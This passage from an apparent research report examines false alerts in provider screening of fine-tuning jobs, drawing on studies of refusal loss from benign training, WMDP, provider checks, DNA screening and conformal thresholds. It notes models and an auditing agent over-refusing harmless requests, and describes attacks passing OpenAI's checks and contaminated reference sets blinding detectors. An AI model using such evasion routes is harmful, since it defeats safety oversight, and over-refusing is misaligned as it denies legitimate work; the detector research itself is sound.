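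The experiment is good evidence that the facts overlap, but only indirect evidence that the overlap causes false alerts, since it did not involve screening. Language models also tend to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is further indirect evidence. This is common enough that researchers have built several test sets to measure it, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used three of them, with more than 2,000 prompts in total. An auditing agent is also a language model, so it may react to alarming words in the same way. The closest thing to direct evidence is the protein job that Egler's agent rated 6 out of 10, apparently because the job's subject led the agent to ask about biological weapons.

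### Similar changes inside the model

For each training example, fine-tuning uses a gradient to work out which way to move the weights to make the desired answer more likely. If a virology lecture and a weapons manual have similar gradients, training on either moves the weights in a similar direction.

The evidence that this happens in legitimate specialist jobs is indirect. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful data. Training on these examples weakened the model's safety. Because the examples were selected for this resemblance, we can't infer from the result how many such examples an ordinary biology or security dataset contains.

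Even tuning on a subject that isn't sensitive may make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that tuning two models on school mathematics substantially reduced their safety, though less than harmful tuning did, and attributes the loss to interference with the internal structure behind refusals. This result may depend on the training setup, however. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tuned one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics, and its refusal rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

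Seth and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether refusals depend on a small, separate part of the weights. If they did, a detector could monitor only that part. One study they cite found that changes to safety and changes to ability are not linearly separable, meaning no simple geometric split puts them in different parts of the weights. A detector for lost safety would then also respond to some harmless learning.

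A direct test would tune some models on legitimate virology, chemistry and security data and others on hazardous material from the same fields, then compare the updates. None of the weight and activation studies described earlier did this.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

There is much more direct evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction-and-answer datasets. They then sent each model 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

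For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after fine-tuning on Dolly. For Llama-2, it rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may forget their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may work against training it to refuse.

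Both models are now obsolete, and neither dataset covers a specialist field. Seth and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four newer open-weight models and included medical and legal data. The table shows each model's average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests before tuning, and how many percentage points that rate changed after one epoch on each kind of harmless data.

| Model | Before tuning | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
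|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Medical tuning had a large effect, but tuning on general instructions had a larger one on the same two models. A detector that counts harmful answers could therefore raise false alerts across the whole customer base, and might flag a general office assistant before a medical one. Specialist customers are probably more likely than general ones to be falsely flagged when the detector, like Egler's agent, tailors its questions to the training data.

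In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. Its score on a medical exam hardly changed (52.5% before tuning, 50.6% after), so it had not measurably gained medical knowledge. Seth and colleagues warn against reading lower refusal rates as evidence of new hazardous knowledge.

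These results come from single training runs at a company that licenses software for repairing such damage, and they depend heavily on the choice of test. The medically tuned Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of requests on HarmBench but only 22.1% on AdvBench. A provider that required at least 50% refusals would release the model if it tested with HarmBench but withhold it if it used AdvBench.

Other studies found smaller effects. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tuned three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data. In the models that already had safety training, the share of harmful requests answered rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B tuned on healthcare data.

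A scoring error made one model's safety appear to collapse in an earlier version of Paramkusham's results. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote a curly one. The program therefore counted refusals as harmful answers, which inflated the model's measured rate of harmful answers several-fold. A provider with the same bug would flag innocent customers whose models had refused correctly.

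Published medical models also vary in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical tuning. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

In security, Han and Takahashi compared eight public models from the Llama-3.2-1B family with the official instruction-tuned version. Their safety scores averaged 4.9 points lower on harmful requests and 4.8 points lower on cyber misuse. But one was the original Llama model from before instruction tuning, not the product of a customer's fine-tuning. Without it, the average drops are 3.1 and 0.6 points. The researchers also chose the models for variety and included some deliberately unsafe ones, so even these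 smaller drops don't estimate the effect of a typical job.

One of the security models in that comparison, CyberXP Agent, scored 16.2 points higher for safety on cyber misuse than the official version, even though it refused fewer harmless requests. It also lost 9.9 points on knowledge and reasoning, so it may have been less able to help with an attack. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) instead found that security tuning produced knowledgeable models that were easier to misuse. However, its training data were "pseudo-malicious", so they are a poor stand-in for a legitimate customer's file. No one appears to have published a comparable measurement for legitimate chemistry tuning.

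Even careful customers cannot count on preventing the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues added 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Paramkusham mixed safety data into the training files and saw harmful answers increase by an average of 9.6 percentage points. But *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that its developers trained for both safety and medicine. Under attack, it showed about 3% to 5% less unsafe behaviour than its base model.

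### WMDP as an alarm for new knowledge

Because lost refusals are weak evidence of new knowledge, a provider might run WMDP before and after each job and flag any job that raises the score. Li and colleagues scored the test by checking which of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability, so the model could not refuse. A provider that scored it this way would be much less likely to mistake lost refusals for new knowledge.

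Harmless specialist training should also raise the score. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, describe the contents of WMDP as "benignly phrased specialized knowledge", and they rewrote its questions in explicitly malicious contexts to test models on harmful tasks. A virology student should do well on the original questions, and so should the gene-therapy company's model, which is more likely to trigger an alert the better its tuning works.

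According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is therefore better for clearing models than for flagging them. But few models would score low enough to be cleared outright. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, two ordinary chat models of the time, answered 65.5% and 76.3% of the biology questions correctly before any unlearning. The provider would instead have to look at how much the score rose over the base model's, and there is little room for a rise if the base model already answers most of the questions correctly.

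There is some evidence that WMDP scores also track knowledge more dangerous than what the public questions cover. While writing the test, the team removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models had similar accuracy on the public and withheld questions, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models.

But this shows only that the two scores fell together when the researchers tried to erase a whole field. A legitimate job might teach general virology and so raise the score on the public questions without changing the score on the withheld ones. A provider could check for this by comparing the gain on WMDP with the gain on an ordinary virology exam. If both rose by the same amount, the customer probably taught the model general virology. A gain on WMDP alone would be more suspicious, though it could also come from a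 legitimate job on a narrow topic such as viral vectors.

### Judging the purpose or the capability

So far we have counted an alert as false if the customer meant no harm. But *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training on harmless chemistry can improve a model's performance on hazardous chemical tasks. Suppose a paint manufacturer tunes a model on its own research, and a detector flags the job because the model has become better at those tasks. Whether the alert is false depends on whether the provider is judging the manufacturer's purpose or the model's capability.

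The case for judging capability is that a model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on why it was made. Even if the manufacturer is honest, an employee could misuse the model or a thief could steal the account. A provider can also test what a model does, but usually has to take the customer's word about its purpose. On this view the alert was correct, and the provider should control who uses the model. Li and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which ordinary users get a model with hazardous knowledge removed and approved users, such as virology researchers, get the full one.

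A rule based only on capability penalises customers for successful training. A chemistry model that has learned more chemistry will often be somewhat better at hazardous chemistry, so a provider that treats every gain as a hazard can't really offer chemistry tuning. Judging purpose instead focuses on what people do with a model. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the work of Qi and colleagues, likewise urges policymakers to focus on overseeing downstream use.

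The stated purpose of training data can also affect what a model learns. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which insecure code that produces emergent misalignment caused little of it when the data presented the code as educational. A detector that looked only at the code would miss this difference. Still, an educational label is weak evidence of the customer's intent, since anyone can add one.

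Capability seems the better standard for deciding whether to release a model, as long as the provider compares the model with what an attacker could already get. Suppose the manufacturer's job raises the model's success rate on hazardous tasks from 20% to 22%, and anyone can download an open-weight model that achieves 40%. Withholding the tuned model would then protect almost nobody. If the job instead raised the rate to 60%, the provider would have good reason to restrict access even if it were certain the manufacturer was honest.

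The provider's options for helping the customer also depend on what changed in the model. Lost refusals can be partly restored. Seth and colleagues adjusted the weights of their clinical model in about four seconds, which raised its HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% without lowering its medical score, so the customer could keep a useful model. Hazardous chemical knowledge is harder to remove because it may be inseparable from the chemistry the customer paid to add.

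### How an average hides the burden on specialists

A detector with an overall false positive rate of only 1% can have a much higher rate on specialist jobs. Suppose that 500 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are specialist work in biology, chemistry or security, and that all 5 malicious jobs are among those 500. If the detector flags 15% of the benign specialist jobs, its overall false positive rate can still be 1%.

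| Jobs | Benign jobs | False positive rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 495 | 15% | 74 |
| Other | 9,500 | 0.27% | 26 |
| All | 9,995 | 1% | 100 |

Specialists submit 5% of the jobs and receive about 74 of the 100 false alerts. A benign specialist job is about 55 times as likely to trigger an alert as any other benign job. A laboratory that submits ten jobs a year has an 80% chance of at least one false alert if the detector's errors are independent, compared with about 3% for a clothing shop that submits the same number. If the errors instead clustered by customer, 15% of laboratories would have all their work delayed.

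Specialist alerts can be more worth reading than others, despite their higher false positive rate, if malicious jobs are concentrated in specialist fields. If all 5 malicious jobs were specialist ones, then at the 56.2% detection rate from Egler's experiment, about 3.6% of specialist alerts would be true and none of the others would be. If the 5 were instead spread evenly across all 10,000 jobs, only about 0.2% of specialist alerts would be true, compared with about 9% of the rest. An attacker who wants hazardous knowledge may have to submit specialist data, while one who only wants to remove refusals can hide among ordinary jobs. The provider doesn't know how common each kind of attacker is, which makes it harder to set separate thresholds by field.

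A small random test could easily miss a high false positive rate on specialist jobs. A sample of 100 benign jobs would contain about five specialist ones, and a detector that wrongly flags 15% of specialist jobs has a 44% chance of flagging none of them. To measure the rate for specialists, the provider has to test many more of their jobs than a small random sample would include.

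## What is known from screening systems in use

A provider that screens thousands of jobs could use its own records to measure how often it wrongly flags specialists and everyone else. Providers' published documentation describes their checks but not the results. The other evidence comes from customers whose jobs failed and from two industries with a similar problem, DNA synthesis and AI model hosting.

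### OpenAI's two checks

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but its checks are still among the best documented. OpenAI checks the training file first, then the finished model.

Customers know the file check mainly from its error message. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the message says that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create a model that would violate them. "Too many" implies a threshold on the number or share of bad examples, but the message doesn't give one. Customers in the thread also complained that the message doesn't identify the bad examples.

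After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, each with its own threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, the company blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds or the number of examples.

Using 13 thresholds instead of one can increase false positives. If a harmless model had a 0.5% chance of failing each category, and the categories were independent, it would have a 6.3% chance of failing at least one. In practice the categories overlap (two cover hate and two cover self-harm), so the figure would be lower, but a provider still has to set each threshold more leniently than it would set a single one.

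No category on OpenAI's list mentions biology, chemistry or computer security. Most concern sexual content, hate, threats, self-harm, violence, propaganda and sensitive data. The closest are "illicit", which covers instructions for illicit acts and has shoplifting as its example, and "advice", which covers any guidance that violates OpenAI's policies. Questions about pathogens or malware could come under either, so OpenAI may still test for them.

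Even if it does test for them, a broad category could hide the result. Suppose the "illicit" category has 200 test questions, 10 of them about pathogens, and a model fails if it gives harmful answers to more than 10% of the 200. A model that answers all 10 pathogen questions and refuses the other 190 gives harmful answers to 5% and passes, while a model that gives mild but forbidden advice on 25 questions about petty theft fails.

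### Checks at other providers

Microsoft also checks both the data and the model. A 2025 version of its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. A job fails before training if the data contain any of these above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and blocks the model if too much of its output is harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft runs the safety evaluation before letting the customer use the partly trained model.

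Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable, and does not store the training data as part of the evaluation. This protects customers' secrets. But unless the company keeps other records, it cannot check later whether a rejection was a mistake, or work out how many jobs a different threshold would have rejected.

Amazon's documentation is less specific. A June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions automated tests that can fail a fine-tuning job if the model's answers conflict with the base model developer's terms. Amazon may still bill the customer for the failed job, whereas Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail its checks. Amazon may also run classifiers on the use of tuned models, with no human review. The version on AWS's European site in October 2026 does not mention fine-tuned models, and it allows human review of flagged traffic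 for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The policy may have changed, or it may only differ by region.

Google Cloud's instructions for creating and monitoring a tuning job include an optional evaluation of answer quality, such as fluency, but no safety check. Google may well run one without describing it there.

Services that tune open-weight models may promise even less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) lets the company monitor customers' data and use, by automated or manual review, but does not require it to. Customers can download the tuned weights of some models. The lab also promises not to use customers' datasets to develop or improve its technology. Depending on how the lab interprets that promise, it might be unable to measure a new detector's false positive rate on past jobs, which would be the most realistic benign sample it could get.

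### Complaints about blocked jobs

OpenAI's support staff advised customers with blocked files to check their data using the company's public moderation tool. Several customers did this, but OpenAI still blocked files in which the tool flagged little or nothing. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the tool flagged almost nothing in the customer's file. Another customer in that thread removed 17 flagged examples out of 900, and OpenAI still blocked the rest. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* lowered the tool's threshold to 0.001 and still found no flagged entries, and the same file worked for tuning GPT-3.5. The customer in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* removed every flagged example before uploading, but the file was still blocked.

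*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) reports that a file failed Microsoft's check for violence although OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged it.

The fine-tuning checks most likely use a different detector from the public tool, or add up small risks across the whole file, as some customers guessed. These customers may well have been right that their data was harmless, but a clean result from the public tool is weak evidence of that, because the tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets that Egler and colleagues tried.

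Several customers whose fine-tuning data was blocked needed objectionable text for legitimate reasons. One was an academic training a model to classify political discourse, and the data included crude language. OpenAI also blocked a public benchmark of political tweets that the same researcher tried instead, and another customer's election campaign emails. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a classifier that needed violent examples, 70 of which had caused Microsoft's check to reject the file. These jobs are hard negatives for a detector of offensive text, as virology is for a detector of biological hazards.

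Other flagged data seem to have little to do with any forbidden subject. thomas11, in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, reported that a $500 job to teach a model a specialised programming language was flagged for "harassment". wguo6358, in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, complained that pictures of industrial settings were rejected. None of these customers described work in biology, chemistry or computer security, so their complaints are weak evidence of how customers in those fields fare.

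Complaints about conflicting verdicts are more informative because they can reveal an error even when no one knows whether the data are harmful. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer ran two jobs at the same time on data that differed only in whether the instructions were labeled "system" or "developer". One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other. Unless that label changes whether a dataset is dangerous, one of the verdicts was wrong.

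In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's new model failed OpenAI's safety evaluation. The customer then reran an earlier job whose model had passed, with the same dataset, random seed and settings, and this time the model failed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and the steps for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

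The reply reads like an admission that the system was at fault, but it gives no details of what OpenAI changed. It also shows that an update can change the false positive rate from one week to the next even if the customers and their data stay the same.

Providers also differ in how much they tell a customer whose file fails. The error message Ayala received gave the number of violent lines and included a field for their line numbers. OpenAI's message didn't identify any lines, so some customers split their files and uploaded each piece to find the one that failed. An attacker can do the same, so withholding line numbers may not hide much from them.

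### Why complaints do not give an error rate

Together, the complaints are good evidence that OpenAI's and Microsoft's systems sometimes block harmless jobs. They don't show how often this happens, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how many wrongly blocked customers never post about it. OpenAI's 2024 figures imply about 330,000 tuned models a year. At that volume, ten complaints a year from wrongly blocked customers would imply a false positive rate of about 0.003% if every such customer posted, but about 1% if only 1 in 330 did.

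Some posters may also be wrong about their data, since a customer with 10,000 examples has probably not read them all. An attacker could post the same complaint as an honest customer.

A fine-tuning job can fail even when no safety check has rejected its data. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer described three jobs that finished training and then failed because the safety evaluation crashed on every attempt. According to the customer, others had seen the same failure in February 2026 with unrelated, harmless datasets. The customer with the industrial images later received a message that the images were "rejected by policy, inaccessible, or too large", so it is unclear whether a safety check had rejected them. Counting every failed job as a false positive would include software faults and broken links.

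Complaints also reveal nothing about the detection rate, because an attacker whose job gets through has no reason to complain.

### Missing counts and real attacks

The providers' documents described above do not state how many jobs the companies flag, how many appeals succeed or how many malicious jobs they have confirmed. They also describe no confirmed case of a customer using fine-tuning to build a dangerous model. Appeals seem to have been slow. In the first forum thread, one customer had waited almost three weeks for a reply to an exemption request, and another had waited a month for OpenAI's researcher access and safety teams to answer.

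The attacks on hosted fine-tuning discussed earlier were researchers' experiments. Egler and colleagues trained eight attacked models through OpenAI's service and could then question them, so the attacks presumably passed the checks in force at the time, unless OpenAI had exempted the team. These eight cases are a poor basis for estimating the detection rate, because the researchers chose attacks whose individual examples look harmless. But they do show that a provider can block a political scientist's tweets and still let through a file that produces a harmful model.

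A count of confirmed malicious jobs would miss the undetected ones, but together with the number of alerts, it would give the detector's precision on real customers. A provider could publish both numbers without revealing its thresholds or anyone's data.

### Graded responses and special access

The fine-tuning checks end in a block or a pass, but OpenAI has more ways to respond when it monitors the use of its models. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. It may first delay an answer while it runs more checks, and it sends no answer if the request fails them. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block an individual user within an organisation, and lists suspicious biological or chemical activity as a possible reason.

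The harm from a false positive depends on the response. An innocent user whose answer is delayed has a short wait, but one who is blocked may be unable to regain access, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual's identifier. The company reserves blocking for violations it is highly confident about, which makes sense because mistakes are so hard to correct. A fine-tuning provider could take a similar approach, for example by delaying a job for a second check before rejecting it.

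OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* acknowledges that the moderation system in Playground, a page where people try out models, will sometimes flag safe text because the company wants to reduce the amount of harmful text it misses. Users can report an error by clicking an icon. A wrong warning beside a paragraph does little harm, but the same policy is harder to defend when a false positive means a customer loses a model.

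Providers can also approve some customers in advance. OpenAI has a special access programme for life scientists who need a less restricted version of its services. Amazon lets approved businesses adjust moderation in four areas, including safety and security, though protections for children and privacy stay on (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). In a reply in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff described a "trust tier" for partners whose uses the company had reviewed. The writer also wished for better precision in telling harmful datasets from harmless ones, and said customers could not bypass the check simply by paying more.

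Such programmes could remove many false alerts. In the earlier example, 10,000 jobs produced 100 false alerts, 74 of them on specialist work. If 80% of those 74 came from approved customers and the provider exempted these customers, about 41 false alerts would remain. Precision would rise from 2.7% to about 6.4%, as long as no attacker had obtained approval. An attacker inside an approved laboratory, or one who had stolen its account, would face less scrutiny.

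Approval also has to cover every check a job goes through. Ayala's organisation already had Microsoft's permission to modify the content filters on deployed models, but the file check rejected its training data. OpenAI describes its life-science programme under the rules for using models, not those for fine-tuning, so a laboratory with special access cannot assume that its training file will pass.

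### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA have a similar problem and have published more about it. Customers send a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, but someone could also order part of a dangerous virus. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that a company can screen both the sequence and the customer.

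*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, which compares orders with sequences from controlled organisms and human viruses. Its developers ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. They investigated every flagged sequence by hand, using a standard program that looks for similar known sequences. The table shows the results, scaled to exactly 150,000 sequences.

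| Result | Share of sequences | Number in 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 96% | 144,000 |
| Match that also occurs in unregulated sequences, not flagged | 2.6% | 3,900 |
| Match to a sequence in common laboratory use, passed | 0.45% | 675 |
| Flagged: from an unregulated virus that can infect humans | 0.455% | 683 |
| Flagged: harmless sequence from a regulated microbe | 0.133% | 200 |
| Flagged: all others | about 0.26% | about 390 |

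SecureDNA flagged 0.85% of sequences. How many of these alerts were false depends on the definition of a false alert. The clearest errors, the harmless sequences from regulated microbes, made up about 16% of alerts. Including the unregulated viruses raises the share to 69%, but several DNA companies had asked for alerts on those viruses. If an alert is false whenever the customer meant no harm, nearly all of them were probably false, because even a sequence from a dangerous virus usually goes to a legitimate laboratory. The researchers classified the sequences and not the customers, so the study does not measure precision in that sense.

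The system avoided many alerts by recognising sequences that originally came from a regulated organism or a human virus but are now common laboratory tools. Without that step, it would have flagged about 1.3% of sequences, 50% more than it did. A fine-tuning provider could do something similar for public datasets that many customers use, although an attacker could hide a few harmful examples in a copy of one.

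These orders show how often ordinary requests raise an alert, but not how many dangerous orders would get through. Measuring that requires submitting dangerous sequences on purpose, as in a seeded test.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) gives a much higher estimate of the alert rate, about 5% of orders. Some of the gap may arise because this estimate counts orders rather than sequences, and one order can contain many sequences. If each sequence has a 0.85% chance of an alert and the chances are independent, an order of six sequences has a 5% chance of at least one. Companies also use different screening tools, and some may flag far more than SecureDNA does.

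Reviewing one flag can take several hours, because an expert has to decide whether the match is real and then verify that the customer is legitimate. If 5% of orders were flagged, a company with 10,000 orders would have 500 flags. At three hours each, reviewing them would take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) contrasts the fairly low cost of screening tools with human review, which generally needs highly skilled staff.

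*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) cites a more recent, lower estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers have a legitimate reason to order flagged sequences. If that is an average over all orders, and companies flag 5% of them, each flag costs about £19. That would not pay for several hours of an expert's time, so either the typical review is much quicker or the two estimates cover different work.

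Reviewing a flagged fine-tuning job is probably similar to reviewing a flagged DNA order. In both cases, a specialist has to understand unfamiliar material and then find out whether the customer has a good reason for it. Confidentiality also causes similar difficulties. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), customers' sequences can be valuable intellectual property, and DNA companies generally sign contracts not to share them with third parties. Private training files may be just as sensitive, which makes it hard for providers to pool their alerts or let outsiders check them.

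Alert rates from DNA synthesis screening are a poor guide to fine-tuning. A DNA company can compare an order with a database of known pathogens, and the sequence it checks is the product it ships. A fine-tuning provider has no comparable database for training data, and it has to predict or test what the model will do after training. A customer can also remove a model's refusals without uploading any dangerous information. Fine-tuning detectors will therefore probably be worse at separating harmful jobs from harmless ones at the same alert rate.

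### Scanning of public model files

Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models, has a different screening problem. Some model files contain code that runs automatically when loaded, and an attacker can use it to take over the user's computer. Scanners look for such code, but much of it is harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

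JFrog, a security company, found a harmless test model on Hugging Face with a file name describing it as benign and any detection as a false positive. The scanners Hugging Face used at the time marked it as unsafe. JFrog argues that such alerts desensitise security teams to real threats, and Axelsson expected the same reaction from his security officer.

In 2025, Hugging Face added a scanner made by JFrog that extracts the code embedded in a model and analyses what it does. JFrog claims that this eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on the site's models. SecurityBrief Asia reports that it also found 25 malicious models that the others had missed. Both figures are JFrog's claims about its own product. The 96% is relative to other scanners, so it cannot be converted into a false positive rate or a precision.

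Even so, a reduction of that size could greatly improve precision. If only 1 in 100 of the old alerts was true, removing 96% of the 99 false ones would leave about four, and precision would rise from 1% to about 20%, provided the new scanner kept the true alert. The improvement comes from checking what the code does, not only whether it is there. The comparable step in fine-tuning is to work out what a trigger or a change in the weights does, which is much harder than reading a program.

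JFrog warns customers not to treat Hugging Face's warnings as conclusive. Its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that some models marked "Dangerous" on the site are harmless and some malicious models are not marked, so JFrog runs a second check on each flagged model.

Some of the files that really were dangerous may also have been uploaded for harmless purposes. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier scan in which JFrog flagged about 100 models. Around a fifth of them opened a connection through which an attacker could in theory control the user's computer. JFrog thought that other security researchers might have uploaded some of the flagged models. Fine-tuning providers face the same problem, since researchers such as Egler and colleagues submit attacks to test the defences. A provider that counted every job with a working attack as malicious could overestimate how many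 of its customers mean harm.

Scanning model files for malicious code resembles fine-tuning screening less than DNA screening does. It protects the person who downloads a file, whereas fine-tuning screening protects other people from what the model's owner might do. A model trained to help with weapons could be stored in a file with no executable code, and a scanner that looks only for malicious code would pass it.

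## How to test a detector without examples of real attacks

A provider that has never confirmed a malicious fine-tuning job can still measure a detector's false positive rate, because that rate depends only on benign jobs and nearly every job a provider receives is benign. Measuring the detection rate requires malicious jobs, which the provider or someone else has to make.

### Setting a threshold from past jobs

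A provider can choose a threshold without any attacks by comparing each new job with past ones. It runs the detector on a reference set of *n* past jobs and counts how many of them, *k*, score at least as high as the new job. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, convert that count into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

The provider flags the job if *p* is no higher than its chosen false positive rate. With 999 reference jobs and a chosen rate of 1%, it flags a new job if at most nine reference jobs score at least as high. A benign job from the same population as the reference jobs is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten.

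These methods are called conformal. They work with any detector and, unlike Parekh's rule of two standard deviations above the average, they don't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. But they don't guarantee that the detector will catch attacks. A detector that scored jobs at random would flag 1% of benign jobs and 1% of attacks.

The 1% is an average over all the reference sets the provider might have drawn. With 999 reference jobs, the threshold from any one set would have an actual false positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. A small reference set can't support a very low rate, because *p* is never below 1/(*n* + 1). In the earlier example with 5 malicious jobs in 10,000, half of the alerts would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.028%. To flag anything at that rate, the provider needs about 3,600 reference jobs.

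The guarantee also requires that future benign jobs resemble past ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the method as a test of whether a new case could have come from the same source as the reference data. An alert therefore means only that the job is unlike the reference jobs, as a job from the provider's first virology customer may be. A new base model or training option can make this assumption false for all customers, much as a lower learning rate pushed two of Khilar's clean models over the threshold.

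Repeat customers can distort the reference set too. If 10,000 reference jobs included the poultry laboratory's 2,200 nearly identical jobs from one year, and those all scored high, they would fill the top fifth of the ranking. At a chosen rate of 1%, the detector would then flag only jobs that scored higher than nearly all of the laboratory's. Using one job per customer would prevent this. The provider should also set the threshold on one month's jobs and check it on the next month's, because mixing the two, a mistake Arp and colleagues call temporal snooping, hides any change over time.

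### Attacks hidden in the reference set

Some of the past jobs may be attacks that nobody noticed. A good detector ranks these attacks near the top, which raises the threshold. The detector then flags fewer benign jobs than the provider intended, but also misses more attacks.

Bashari and colleagues measured this on six image datasets, with pictures from a different collection as the outliers. The next table shows the average results for a chosen false positive rate of 1%.

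| Outliers in the reference set | False positive rate, set left as it was | False positive rate, top 50 checked by hand | Outliers caught after checking, relative to no checking | False positive rate, top scores removed unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.52 times | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.79 times | 3.6% |

Checking the 50 highest-scoring cases by hand and removing only the confirmed outliers recovered most of the lost detection. Removing the top scores without checking them raised the false positive rate well above 1%, because it also removed unusual but legitimate cases. Using the 50 checks to build a small, clean reference set instead left the detector unable to flag anything at the chosen false positive rate of 1%, because the lowest possible p-value with 50 reference cases is about 2%.

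If 5 of the 10,000 reference jobs are hidden attacks, the contamination hardly matters at a chosen false positive rate of 1%, because the threshold sits at about the 100th highest score and the attacks can take at most five of the top 100 places. At 0.028%, however, the detector flags a new job only if no more than one reference job scores as high. Two hidden attacks with very high scores would stop it from flagging almost any new job.

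This problem arises whenever the provider wants half its alerts to be true. The false positive rate must then be lower than the base rate (unless the detector catches nearly every attack), so an uncleaned reference set contains more attacks than the number of jobs allowed above the threshold. Checking jobs by hand before removing them should help, provided the reviewers can recognise an attack. If they remove innocent customers' jobs by mistake, they will raise the false positive rate, just as removing jobs without checking does.

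A particle physics paper, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), found the same effect. With 5% contamination, the actual false positive rate was only about 0.9% when the chosen rate was 5%. The paper describes this as failing safe, which is reasonable in physics, where a false discovery is the error to avoid. It is not safe for a provider that considers a missed attack the worse error.

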